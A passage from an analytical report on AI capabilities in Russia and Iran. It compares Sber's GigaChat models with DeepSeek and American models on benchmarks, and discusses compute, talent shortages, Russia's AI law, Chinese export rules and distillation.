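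The first result is the least informative, because few people would rate their own skill as unimportant. The question about a larger budget is a better guide to what researchers lacked. Fewer than 2% of the people on CSET's contact lists answered, and all worked in a country with good access to chips. Respondents who used the most compute worried more about getting enough of it and were more likely to put it first in their budgets.

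The survey came a few months before ChatGPT. Its lead author, Musser, later warned policymakers against planning around "a few important but anomalous language models". Those models have since become central to the field. The respondents also expected compute to matter less. While 59% strongly agreed that it had driven progress over the previous decade, only 40% strongly agreed that it would do so over the next. So far, the leading companies have kept spending more on compute.

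These results are out of date for a developer that wants to train a frontier model, but they may still describe small projects well. For example, a group in Tehran that adapts an open-weight model, or trains a program to recognise objects in satellite images, needs few chips and could easily be short of staff.

### How Russia and Iran compare

| | People who have trained large models | Recruitment from abroad | Advanced chips |
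|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese laboratories | Many, at several companies | Mostly Chinese researchers returning home | Limited by export controls |
| Meta | Many | Open to almost anyone | Ample |
| United Arab Emirates | Few, mostly foreign | Very open | Available with American approval |
| Russia | A few teams, mainly at Sber and Yandex | Very little | Under sanctions |
| Iran | No well-documented team | Very little | Under sanctions |

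Russia most resembles China, but on a much smaller scale. Both have home-trained engineers who can build a model from scratch, and neither can freely buy chips. *GigaChat Family*, the paper on Sber's models, has 33 entries in its credits, including repeated names but excluding infrastructure staff, while DeepSeek lists 148 researchers and engineers for V3. The open GigaChat base model also took less than a sixteenth of V3's compute. If a few people leave DeepSeek, others who have worked on the same systems can take over, but Sber's smaller team is less protected against departures.

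China also gains more people from abroad than Russia does. At least 80 of DeepSeek's authors have been affiliated with an American institution, and most of them now work in China. Wachs found almost no developers moving to Russia.

Russia could cover the salaries needed to keep a small team, because a bank like Sber can afford to pay DeepSeek's rates. But an American company may offer the team's best members two or three times as much, along with more chips and no risk of conscription. Even if their salaries were matched, they could still leave for the chips or to avoid conscription.

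Like the Emirates when they began, Iran has ambition but little visible experience of large training runs. It lacks the Emirates' access to chips and foreign staff, and the weak rial makes foreign salaries more attractive to Iranians. Its advantage over the Emirates is its own universities and its many scholars abroad. DeepSeek's core team suggests how valuable such people can be to a program at home, but few Iranians who study abroad return.

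## The models Russia and Iran have built

Despite its small team and limited supply of chips, Sber has released a new flagship GigaChat model about every four months since November 2025. It publishes the models' parameters and test scores, so GigaChat provides the best evidence of how much a shortage of skill holds back a country under sanctions, although Sber measured most of the scores itself.

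| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Approximate pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview and 3.1 Ultra | November 2025 and March 2026 | 702 billion | 36 billion | 2.4–4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | 432 billion | 28 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| GigaChat 4 | November 2026 | 708 billion | 41 billion | 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The compute figures come from the rule of six and are rough because public token counts disagree. For the Preview, SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, a product listing, gives 14 trillion tokens, while immers.cloud's *GigaChat3-702B-A36B-preview*, a cloud company's sales page, gives more than 20 trillion. The higher figure may belong to a small model that Sber released at the same time, since immers.cloud's *GigaChat3-10B-A1.8B* also lists 20 trillion tokens for that model. Antipov's *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра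 с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (2026) reports that Sber raised its pre-training target from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion for GigaChat 4. The table uses 11 trillion for version 3.5 and a range of 11 to 20 trillion for version 3.

### GigaChat 3 and DeepSeek-V3 at similar compute

Sber based the design of GigaChat 3 on DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, but trained the model from scratch on its own text, according to *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, the page Sber's developers (salute-developers) published with the model. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, similar to the compute used for GigaChat 3. Any large difference in quality should therefore come from the training text, the methods or the people.

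In November 2025 Sber announced that the Preview had beaten DeepSeek V3.1 in Russian. Business Report's *Europe’s largest open-source AI release* (2025), a sponsored article, describes the Preview as still in training at the time. *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, which Sber published four months after the announcement, gives scores on 11 tests for the Preview, version 3.1 and DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3. The Preview averages 60%, below DeepSeek's model at 65% and version 3.1 at 67%.

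Most of version 3.1's lead over DeepSeek comes from T-Math, a mathematics test on which it scored twice as high. Without T-Math, both average 70%. GigaChat does better on competition mathematics and the Russian general-knowledge quiz, while DeepSeek does better on school and university subjects in both Russian and English. Sber needed about as much compute as DeepSeek to build an equally good model, and finished it a year later.

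Methods improved during that year. If required compute fell threefold, a developer that had kept pace with DeepSeek's methods could have built the model with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Sber used 2.2 to 3.9 times as much. In the catch-up formula, needing that much more compute adds 0.7 to 1.2 years to the wait with a flat budget. The range of 2.2 to 3.9 includes the factor of 2.3 that Mertens and colleagues estimated between DeepSeek and a typical small developer, though their estimate for DeepSeek is very uncertain.

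Part of this handicap may have been temporary, because a team's first run at a new size is unlikely to be its most efficient. Version 3 used more than ten times as much compute as the open GigaChat base model that Sber described in 2025, which took less than 2 × 10²³ FLOP. But the comparison leaves out the compute Sber used to write 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic data, which could add another tenth.

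Sber still reached the level of older American models sooner than a simple compute-based forecast would predict. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Kumar and Manning put its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 13 times what GigaChat 3 used if Sber trained it on 14 trillion tokens. If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, a developer with GigaChat 3's compute should match GPT-4o after 28 months. GigaChat 3.1 did so within about 22 months, at least on the Russian test set MERA, where it scored 71% and GPT-4o had scored 64%. That result implies that required compute fell about fourfold a year if Sber is as efficient as OpenAI, and faster if it is less efficient. A Russian test favours Sber, but the example suggests that a low estimate of algorithmic progress can hide the effect of a skill shortage.

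The smaller model, GigaChat 3 Lightning, shows more clearly what Sber's engineers were good at. It has 1.8 billion active parameters, and salute-developers compare it with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Lightning scored 65% on the Russian quiz, against 32% for Qwen. Qwen did better on a set of 500 mathematics problems, with 89% against Lightning's 70%, and on a programming test, with 88% against 70%. Alibaba trained its model on 36 trillion tokens, so it used about four times as much compute even if Lightning was trained on 20 trillion. That alone could explain a good part of the gap in mathematics and programming, but not Lightning's lead on the quiz, which probably reflects its Russian training text and larger total parameter count.

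### A strong base model that could not do the work

The Preview was worse at conversation than the model it was meant to replace. Sber compares models in "arenas", in which a judge picks the better of two answers. The Preview averaged 44% across four arenas, while the older GigaChat 2 Max averaged 59%. A likely reason, mentioned in *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, is that the Preview had not gone through a full stage of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a kind of post-training that uses pairs of better and worse answers. Version 3.1 had gone through that stage, and it averaged 82%, ahead of DeepSeek's 74%.

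Sber's engineers had to rework DPO for a mixture-of-experts model of this size. They ran the stage in FP8, a format that needs much less memory because it stores each number in eight bits instead of the usual 16. Developers often compress a finished model into this format, which can make its answers slightly worse. Training in FP8 lets the model adapt to the lower precision, and Sber found that this recovered the lost quality and sometimes gave better results than the 16-bit version. The engineers also adjusted the training to stop the model from getting stuck repeating the same text.

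Version 3.1 was better at conversation but still not good at long practical tasks. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software, and Terminal-Bench 2 tests whether it can complete jobs through a computer's command line. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the description Sber published with its July 2026 model, gives results for both.

| Test | GigaChat 3.1 | GigaChat 3.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
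|---|---|---|---|
| Short programming tests, base models (average) | 66.7 | 71.9 | 65.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 8.6 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 29.2 |
| TAU2-bench (customer service with software tools) | 41.9 | 68.7 | 66.0 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 31.0 | 43.7 | 45.0 |
| MATH 500 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 91.4 |
| MERA | 71.2 | 67.3 | 61.7 |

The first row covers base models, which have been through pre-training but not the later stages. Version 3.1's base model was slightly better than DeepSeek's at writing short programs, yet the finished model fixed only a fifth as many software faults. Pre-training had evidently gone well, so the weakness was most likely in post-training. To fix a fault in a large project, a model has to find the right file, run the tests, read the error and try again, and it learns to do this mainly by practising in working software environments.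 Short programming tests do not measure these skills, so the base models may have differed in ways the first row does not show.

Four months later, Sber's version 3.5 had almost closed the gap on SWE-bench, but it still scored less than half as much as DeepSeek on Terminal-Bench. The supply of practice tasks may explain the difference. SWE-bench tasks all have the same form, and developers have published large collections of similar ones for training. Nebius, the company that split from Yandex, released more than 21,000 in 2025. Terminal-Bench's command-line jobs are more varied, from configuring a server to recovering a damaged file, so a team has to build many more kinds of training environment itself. Sber does not say which tasks it trained on.

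Version 3.5 was the first to include online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from judgements of answers it has just produced. Sber credits this stage with the gains in following instructions and in the arenas, but not with the gains in software repair. The model lost four points on MERA but improved at almost everything else. A small team has to choose what to work on, and Sber seems to have given up some performance in Russian for better performance on practical tasks.

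These comparisons favour Sber because they show DeepSeek's V3.2 without its reasoning mode. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that V3.2 scored 73% on SWE-bench Verified with reasoning switched on. Sber's version 3.5 was also an "instant" model that answers without long reasoning, so Sber compared the two in similar modes, but DeepSeek's best was well ahead of Sber's.

### Keeping a new design stable

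GigaChat 3 mostly followed a design that DeepSeek had already tested at full size. For version 3.5, Sber's engineers changed attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. In a standard design, the computation for attention and the record of earlier text held in memory both grow with the length of the text. The engineers replaced DeepSeek's attention method in some layers with Gated DeltaNet, which needs less computation and keeps a summary of fixed size. The new model needs about a quarter as much memory per token for its record of earlier text.

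Changes like this can make training unstable. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* describes how the team paired each change that made the model faster with another that kept training steady. The main stabilizing change, GatedNorm, addresses how large networks tend to push most of the signal through a single token or feature, which keeps the numbers elsewhere within a stable range. Nobody controls this process directly, and it can add noise in a large model.

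GatedNorm gives the network a direct way to control the size of its signals. After the usual normalisation, it multiplies each feature by an adjustable gate:

output = normalised signal × 2σ(z)

Here z is a number the network learns, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start of training, z is close to zero and σ(z) is about 0.5, so the factor of 2 makes the gate about 1 and leaves the signal nearly unchanged. Without the 2, the gate would roughly halve the signal from the first step. During training, the network can learn which features to turn down.

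The details are small, but a team has to know that such a problem exists, find a remedy and test it at several sizes. Sber's engineers have shown that they can do this. Most of the components still came from others, with DeltaNet coming from researchers abroad and the method in the remaining layers from DeepSeek. Sber was the first to train this combination at this size and developed ways to keep it stable.

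The resulting base model averages 72.3% on 11 general tests, against 71.5% for DeepSeek V3.2's base model and 71.9% for the newer V4 Flash's. It also averages higher in mathematics and programming. If Sber did train it on 11 trillion tokens, the training took little more than half the compute used for the original DeepSeek-V3.

GigaChat's lead over DeepSeek V3.2 on general tests depends on one test, MMLU-Pro, on which GigaChat scored 75% and DeepSeek scored 62%. On the other ten, DeepSeek averages 72.4% and GigaChat 72.0%. DeepSeek is ahead on the original MMLU, which covers much the same subjects with easier questions. This may be partly because GigaChat saw more exam questions and worked answers during pre-training. Such text helps a base model with the format of a test, an advantage that shrinks once every model has been post-trained. Among the finished models, DeepSeek scores five points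 higher on MMLU-Pro.

### GigaChat 4 and the lag behind the leaders

Sber released GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026. According to the bank's announcement, relayed in CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026), the model can plan a task, carry it out and correct its own mistakes for several hours without supervision. It can both answer quickly and reason at length, which previously required separate models. It handles about a million tokens at once, four times as many as version 3.5, using a method from DeepSeek that picks out the most relevant earlier passages. For each token, it uses eight of 256 specialised parts of the network plus one that is always active, as DeepSeek-V3 does.

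GigaChat 4's scores on practical tasks rose sharply. Antipov reports that it scored 81% on SWE-bench Verified and 71% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek 4.1 scored 62%, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 72% and France's Mistral 4 Large scored 78%. GigaChat 4 did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, answering 24% correctly compared with 43% for DeepSeek 4.1. Sber ran all of these comparisons with its own procedure.

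How much GigaChat 4 improved on version 3.5 depends on the test set-up. In November Sber reported that version 3.5 scored 65% on SWE-bench and 30% on Terminal-Bench, up from 43% and 13% in July. Sber may have tested the reasoning version in November, or used a better program for passing commands between the model and the computer. The 22-point rise in version 3.5's SWE-bench score is larger than the 16-point gap between it and GigaChat 4. Sber's results also vary on simpler tests, with version 3.1 scoring 89% on MATH 500 in March and 83% in July.

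The best way to estimate Sber's lag is to find the first American model that scored about as well. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each published scores on one of these tests when they released the models below.

| Test | GigaChat 4 | American model with a similar or higher score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9% (November 2025) | 12 months |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 71.3% | GPT-5.3-Codex, 77.3% (February 2026) | 10 months |
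| Humanity's Last Exam | 23.9% | Grok 4 without tools, 25.4% (July 2025) | 16 months |

Sber is therefore about 10 to 16 months behind on public tests. The true lag is probably longer. CAISI and Artificial Analysis both found that Chinese models do worse on private tests than on public ones, and the same may well be true of a Russian model whose developer chose the tests. The top scores on SWE-bench Verified are also close to the maximum, so a model can match them and still be much less capable than the leaders.

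The longest lag is on the test of expert knowledge and reasoning. Practical skills such as repairing software improve quickly with the right training environments, and Sber caught up on them within months of making them a priority. Answering a specialist question about organic chemistry or ancient inscriptions depends more on what the model learned in pre-training, so a developer with too few chips can do less about it. The lag would therefore fit a shortage of compute better than a shortage of skill. But DeepSeek's reasoning training could also be better than Sber's, and one test can't distinguish between these explanations.

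Training GigaChat 4 took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only one and a half times as much as DeepSeek-V3 took two years earlier and about an eighth of what GPT-4o took in 2024. Yet GigaChat 4 is far better than either at long practical tasks. A forecaster who had estimated Russia's progress from pre-training compute alone would have missed most of this improvement.

### Rankings and exams outside Sber

Sber announced in November 2025 that the Preview was first on MERA, with 68%. Version 3.1 scored 71% the following March, but the *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* entry on the MERA leaderboard ranks it 22nd. It may have ranked higher at first, since positions change as other developers add models. Sber's lead in Russian did not last long against foreign developers, who have much more compute and do not specialise in the language.

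The separate parts of MERA show the same split between language and reasoning as the tests above. Version 3.1 came ninth on the Russian school-leaving exam with 69%, close to the human comparison group's 70%, and ninth on a television quiz that relies on wordplay. It came 38th on mathematics and logic problems and 70th on questions that require combining facts from two texts. The test instructions required the model to give only the answer, without working, which may have lowered its scores on problems that need several steps.

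Skoltech professors gave GigaChat a more independent test in March 2026. They wrote 500 new multiple-choice questions, which the model could not have seen in training, on nine areas of computer science, from databases to security. Skoltech's *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science* (2026) reports that the model got 77% right and received the grade "good", the second highest in the Russian system. GigaChat's published scores on similar tests therefore probably reflect real knowledge. The result does not help to estimate the lag, because no foreign model took the same test.

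### How Sber explains its lag

Herman Gref, Sber's chief executive, said at the company's GigaConf conference in 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that he expected the gap to persist, the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва reported. He blamed a shortage of chips, saying that the developers who can run the most experiments in parallel are winning and that this takes a lot of computing capacity.

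Sber's managers have described the resources AI needs differently when promoting their models. Andrey Belevtsev, head of technology, told Business Report in 2025 that world-class AI requires massive resources and strong research teams, and that Sber has both. *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Anton Frolov, who leads the development of GigaChat, as saying in July 2026 that version 3.5 proved that a strong model is possible with "fundamentally fewer resources".

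Gref has reasons to blame chips rather than people. Sanctions caused the chip shortage, whereas Sber's management would be partly responsible for a lack of skilled staff. Blaming chips also supports the case for more government help with buying hardware and building data centres, and it avoids insulting the engineers Sber wants to keep. His admission of a lag is harder to explain as self-interest, so it is more credible. Six months is probably too short an estimate, since the Chinese company MiniMax reported 80% on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, nine months before GigaChat 4.

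CAISI estimated in April that DeepSeek was eight months behind the American frontier, and scaling01's trend lines showed the best Chinese models six months behind in July. Adding the six months from Gref's estimate puts Russia 12 to 14 months behind, in the middle of the range from the public tests.

The number of experiments gives a rough check on the claim about chips. Frolov said Sber more than doubled its experiments to 1,500 for version 3.5. If each was the size of a typical trial run at Hugging Face, with 1 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens, all 1,500 would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a quarter of the compute for the final run. A developer with enough compute for the final run could therefore run these experiments too.

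If the 1,500 trials were larger and each used one hundredth of the final run's compute, together they would use 15 times as much as that run. Experiments with reinforcement learning also use a lot of compute, because the model has to make many attempts at every task. A shortage of chips therefore forces Sber to judge ideas from small trials, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Experienced researchers make fewer mistakes of this kind, so the shortages of chips and of experienced researchers each make the other more harmful.

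Sber has not published its total research compute, but figures for the Chinese companies allow a rough estimate. Final training runs made up 12% of research and development compute at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. If Sber's share was similar, research and development for GigaChat 4 took 2.2 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. That would require about 1,700 to 3,200 H100 chips running for a year at 40% of their theoretical speed. At the prices Denain and Wu used, it would cost $23 million to $83 million, at most 2% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024.

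Sber made a profit of more than 1.5 trillion roubles, or about $17 billion, in 2024, so money is not the obstacle. It is harder for Sber to get chips that the United States does not allow companies to sell to Russia. It has at least some of them, since it ran version 3.1's MERA tests on 32 H100s, and its instructions for running GigaChat 4 assume 16. The number it has for training is not public.

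Gref's diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. Sber has much less compute than its American rivals, and a larger supply would let it test more ideas. But GigaChat 3 used about as much pre-training compute as DeepSeek-V3 and came out a year later, and Sber released the Preview without a stage of post-training that other developers had used for years. Those delays reflect the team's limited know-how at the time as well as its limited resources. The gains of the following year suggest that the team learned quickly.

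Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of Russia's presidential administration, answered Gref at the conference by playing down the race for better models. He argued that adding parameters eventually stops being worthwhile and that how people use a model matters more. This argument is convenient for a government that cannot easily supply more chips, and it resembles President Pezeshkian's emphasis on practical uses in Iran.

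### Yandex: own models and Chinese ones

Yandex has the other Russian team that can train a large model, but it has not always chosen to do so from scratch. For its fifth generation of models, released in February 2025, it trained the 8-billion-parameter YandexGPT 5 Lite from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens. For the larger YandexGPT 5 Pro, it started from the parameters of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and continued training on its own data.

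By the rule of six, training the Lite model took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5-32B on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Starting the Pro model from Qwen was attractive because it gave Yandex the benefit of about five times as much pre-training compute as it had used for the Lite model, and probably more than Sber used for GigaChat 3.

Yandex's use of Qwen is weak evidence that the company lacks skill. Its engineers had just trained a smaller model with more than three times the compute used for Sber's open GigaChat base model. They seem to have decided that their chips were better used for later training than for repeating work Alibaba had already done. Other Russian companies made the same choice, including T-Bank, which built T-pro 2.0 on Qwen3.

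Sber's engineers have now taken four flagship models through post-training, pre-trained at least three of them from scratch and solved stability problems along the way. A team that starts from Qwen gets just as much practice at post-training, where GigaChat 3.1 was weakest, but little at pre-training. It would therefore find it harder to continue alone if Alibaba stopped releasing its models.

In October 2025 Yandex relaunched its voice assistant Alice as Alice AI, a chatbot that can also carry out tasks in the company's other services. Alice gives Yandex years of requests from millions of Russians, a resource that Sber had to build up more recently. But Yandex publishes much less than Sber about its largest models, so outsiders cannot compare their compute and scores as they can for Sber's.

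### Persian models and Iran's national platform

No Iranian developer has documented training a large model from scratch, as Sber has. The best-known Persian models are adaptations of small foreign ones, and most of the computation behind them took place abroad.

| Persian model | Foreign model it started from | Parameters | Pre-training compute of the foreign model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersianMind | Llama 2 (Meta) | 7 billion | 8 × 10²² FLOP |
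| Maral | Mistral-7B (Mistral) | 7 billion | not published |
| Dorna 2 (Part AI) | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 8 billion | 7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Persian-Phi | Phi-3 Mini (Microsoft) | 3.8 billion | 8 × 10²² FLOP |

PersianMind shows how little a developer needs for such a project. In 2024 its makers added 10,000 Persian pieces to Llama 2's vocabulary and trained the model on about 2 billion tokens of Persian. By the rule of six, that took at most 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of what Meta had used to train Llama 2. A single H800 chip could do it in about two and a half days. GigaChat 4 took almost 60,000 times as much compute. PersianMind roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a test of reading Persian texts.

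A Persian model adapted this way can be useful to people in Iran, but most of its knowledge comes from the foreign model. Its developers learn how to prepare Persian text, change a vocabulary and run post-training on a few chips, but not how to keep a thousand chips working together, choose among trillions of tokens or fix a training run that has gone wrong. Those skills are most of what Sber's engineers had to learn to build GigaChat 3.

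A lack of chips does not fully explain why Iran has no equivalent of Sber's early models. Training the open GigaChat base model took less than 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which 100 H800 chips could perform in about two months. A government could plausibly buy that many chips through intermediaries despite the sanctions. A shortage of Persian text would not rule out such a model either, since it could learn mostly from English, as GigaChat did.

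Iranian developers may have decided that training their own model was not worth the effort. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters took more than three times as much compute to train as the GigaChat base model, and anyone can download it. A team that used its chips to train a weaker model would gain mainly experience, which is hard to justify to a company that needs a product. That experience could be more valuable to a state, which has to consider that it may one day be unable to get a suitable foreign model.

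The national platform that Vice President Afshin presented in March 2025 was meant to give Iran more independence. Sharif University of Technology said the platform would work without the international internet, but that does not establish who trained the model inside it. During an internet shutdown, a ministry can run Llama or Qwen on its own servers just as well as it can run a model built in Tehran.

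The war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, just before the platform's planned public release. War makes such a platform more useful, because a service inside the country can keep running when Iran's authorities cut off most access to the international internet, as they did during the war of June 2025. War also makes the platform harder to finish, because staff may leave or have more urgent work, and new hardware is more difficult to bring in.

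Unreliable electricity is another obstacle. A thousand H100 chips with their servers and cooling need about 1.5 megawatts, which is little for a country of Iran's size. But they need it without interruption, and Iran had frequent power cuts even before the war. Generators can cover short cuts, but a long training run during a bombing campaign would also need a site that the attackers do not hit.

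Sber's history suggests how long it takes to build the experience Iran lacks. Sber released Russian models in the style of GPT-3 in 2020, launched GigaChat in April 2023 and published its first model of DeepSeek-V3's size in November 2025. Iran could move faster by using open training software and recipes that did not exist in 2020, but Sber had the steady backing of a very rich bank and did not have to stop for a war at home.

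## Replacing home-grown expertise with open models, distillation and AI agents

Iran would probably need years to build a team as experienced as Sber's. It could avoid some of that work by downloading a model that someone else trained or by training its own model on the answers of a stronger model. It could also give the engineering to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Russia has its own developers, but its companies already rely heavily on foreign models.

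### Chinese models in Russian companies

Yandex sells access to language models through Yandex AI Studio. In the first half of 2026 the platform processed 597 billion tokens, 18 times as many as a year earlier, according to the business daily Kommersant. Yandex's own models handled 54% of them, Alibaba's Qwen 21%, DeepSeek 13.5% and GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 7.5%. These shares may understate the dependence on China, because Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro from Qwen.

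Growth was similar elsewhere. MWS Cloud, part of the telecoms company MTS, told Kommersant that its customers used 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the same half-year, 11 times as many as in all of 2025. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) puts Qwen first with 261 billion tokens, followed by Z.ai's GLM with 91 billion and Moonshot's Kimi with 81 billion. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that, according to market participants, demand grew because Chinese models now come close to American ones and cost less, and because Russian customers can pay for them despite sanctions.

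These growth rates start from a low base. If the models on MWS Cloud average 30 billion active parameters, 400 billion tokens take about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. Fifteen H100 chips running at a tenth of their theoretical speed could process them in half a year, although a real service needs more chips for busy hours. Experts quoted in ComNews' *Российские компании массово перешли на китайские LLM* (2026) say some of the demand comes from new uses and trial projects, so the figures don't show that companies dropped Western models. Token counts also include standing instructions and repeated requests.

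Downloading a model removes the need to train one, but someone still has to run it. In November, Kommersant reported a comparison by Nodul in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about 4,000 roubles through Yandex AI Studio and 443 roubles through foreign resellers. The gap could be due to expensive chips, inefficient serving, or a high margin on customers who need a provider inside Russia.

### What it takes to adapt an open model

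Companies seldom publish how many people worked on an adapted model or for how long. The best public clue is still the single researcher at Pluralis who reproduced the main stages of post-training on one machine within weeks. A useful product takes longer, because specialists have to write examples and tests for the task. Thomson Reuters did this with Qwen, adapting it into a system called Snowdon and then building Thomson-1 on top of that. Fortune (2026) reports that Thomson-1 will take over document reviews that previously ran on Anthropic's Claude. A reasonable guess is that a project of this kind takes a few engineers and specialists some months. Both Russia and Iran can find such people.

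An institution that depends on someone else's model also needs staff who can replace it. Vladislav Kudinov, technical director of the Russian company Veai, told ComNews that a fallback should exist before a model becomes part of a critical process. He recommends testing several model families on the same tasks and putting a single gateway between the model and the institution's other software, so that staff can switch models without rebuilding that software. This is ordinary software engineering, and people who can do it are much easier to hire than people with experience of large training runs.

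Adapting open models is already common in Russia. AKM's *The share of large Russian companies using generative AI has exceeded 70%* reports that large companies most often choose open models and adjust them. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes Russia as building on Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek instead of training large models from scratch. That description fits most of the country's applied work, but it overlooks Sber, which has trained large models from scratch.

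### Russia's AI law

President Vladimir Putin signed Russia's first federal AI law on 26 July 2026. It applies to models with at least 1 billion parameters and creates two privileged categories, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*. A "sovereign" model must stay under a Russian developer's control throughout its life, and the developer must be able to reproduce it completely. A "national" model may contain foreign components with open licences, as long as the Russian developer controls them. Both kinds must run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia and pass a government check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

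A model built on Qwen could therefore count as national but hardly as sovereign, because Alibaba has not released the training data needed to reproduce Qwen. GigaChat is more likely to count as sovereign because Sber trained it from scratch, although much of its design came from DeepSeek. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*, most Russian models would not qualify. The stricter rules that define the categories do not take effect until March 2027.

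From that month the government may also specify when organisations can use only sovereign or national models, according to *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* by the law firm Lidings. A transition period runs until September 2032. *Russia adopted its first AI law*, by AEB, an association of European companies in Russia, describes the law as a framework that still lacks specific penalties.

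The national category matters most for the supply of expertise. If a model in this category is enough under the future rules, a ministry can comply by using an adapted Chinese model, and its supplier needs no one who can pre-train a model. The government check does add post-training work, because developers have to make the model refuse or rephrase answers that officials would object to. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* describes a familiar pattern in which import substitution produces formal compliance more than independence. Even Sber may become more dependent on China, since it said in May 2026 that it was looking for Chinese chips to run GigaChat.

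### If China restricts its models

On 16 October 2026 China's government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the restrictions would cover models with more than 2 trillion parameters, about three times the size of DeepSeek-V3 or GigaChat 4. Models trained on "important data" would be restricted at any size, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

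The effect on Russia and Iran depends on how they get the model. The table combines the commerce ministry's explanations, which the state news agency Xinhua published, with the two reports above.

| Technology or route | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Exempt |
| New open-weight release of a restricted model | Near-automatic licence |
| Restricted model installed on a customer's servers abroad | Licence required |
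| Access through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |
| Model trained on "core data" | Export banned |
| AI technology for generating and altering malicious code | Export banned |
| AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities | Licence required |

If the rules take effect in this form, little would change for Russian and Iranian users, who could keep every model they have downloaded and would probably get most new open ones. The spokesperson also promised extra help with technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, of which Iran is a founding member. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and received permission for open releases, according to a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster.

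But the rules would give Beijing a way to stop releases later. Until the final list takes effect, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) requires exporters of the listed technologies to register the recipient, the country and the intended use. Officials can issue licences automatically, but they could also stop doing so. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Chinese authorities discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models in July. Developers may also stop publishing for commercial reasons. Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba, whose models Russians use most, had shown signs of moving towards closed releases.

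The effect of such a stop would differ between the two countries. Russia could fall back on GigaChat, which Herman Gref puts about six months behind Chinese models. GigaChat reached MiniMax's score on SWE-bench Verified nine months after MiniMax did. Losing new Chinese weights would therefore set Russian users back by six to nine months at first. The setback would grow if Chinese developers also stopped publishing their methods, because Sber's engineers have borrowed many of them.

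Iran has no comparable model of its own. It could keep using the last model it downloaded, switch to other open-weight models from America, Europe or the Emirates, or take one from Sber, which is looking for customers among governments that want their own AI but cannot afford to build it. If all of these suppliers stopped providing new models, Iran would fall about another year behind every year until it had trained a team.

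### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation goes a step further than adaptation, because a developer can use it to move a skill from one model into another. The stronger model, or teacher, answers a large set of questions, usually writing out its reasoning. The developer discards answers that fail a check and trains the student to predict the remaining ones token by token. Training minimises

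loss = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the teacher's token at position t and p is the probability the student gives it. This is the same objective as in pre-training, with the teacher's answers in place of web text. In the original form of distillation, the student learns the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next token, q:

loss = −Σₜ Σᵥ q(v) log p(v).

Here v runs over every token in the vocabulary. The second form gives the student more information per token because it includes the probabilities the teacher assigned to alternative tokens. A developer can get all of these probabilities by running an open-weight teacher on its own machines, while companies that sell access to a closed model usually return only the text.

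Developers trained several sizes of Qwen2.5 on answers from DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI compares the resulting models' scores on AIME (a mathematics competition for school students), MATH (a broader set of mathematics problems) and GPQA (a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
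| Qwen, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
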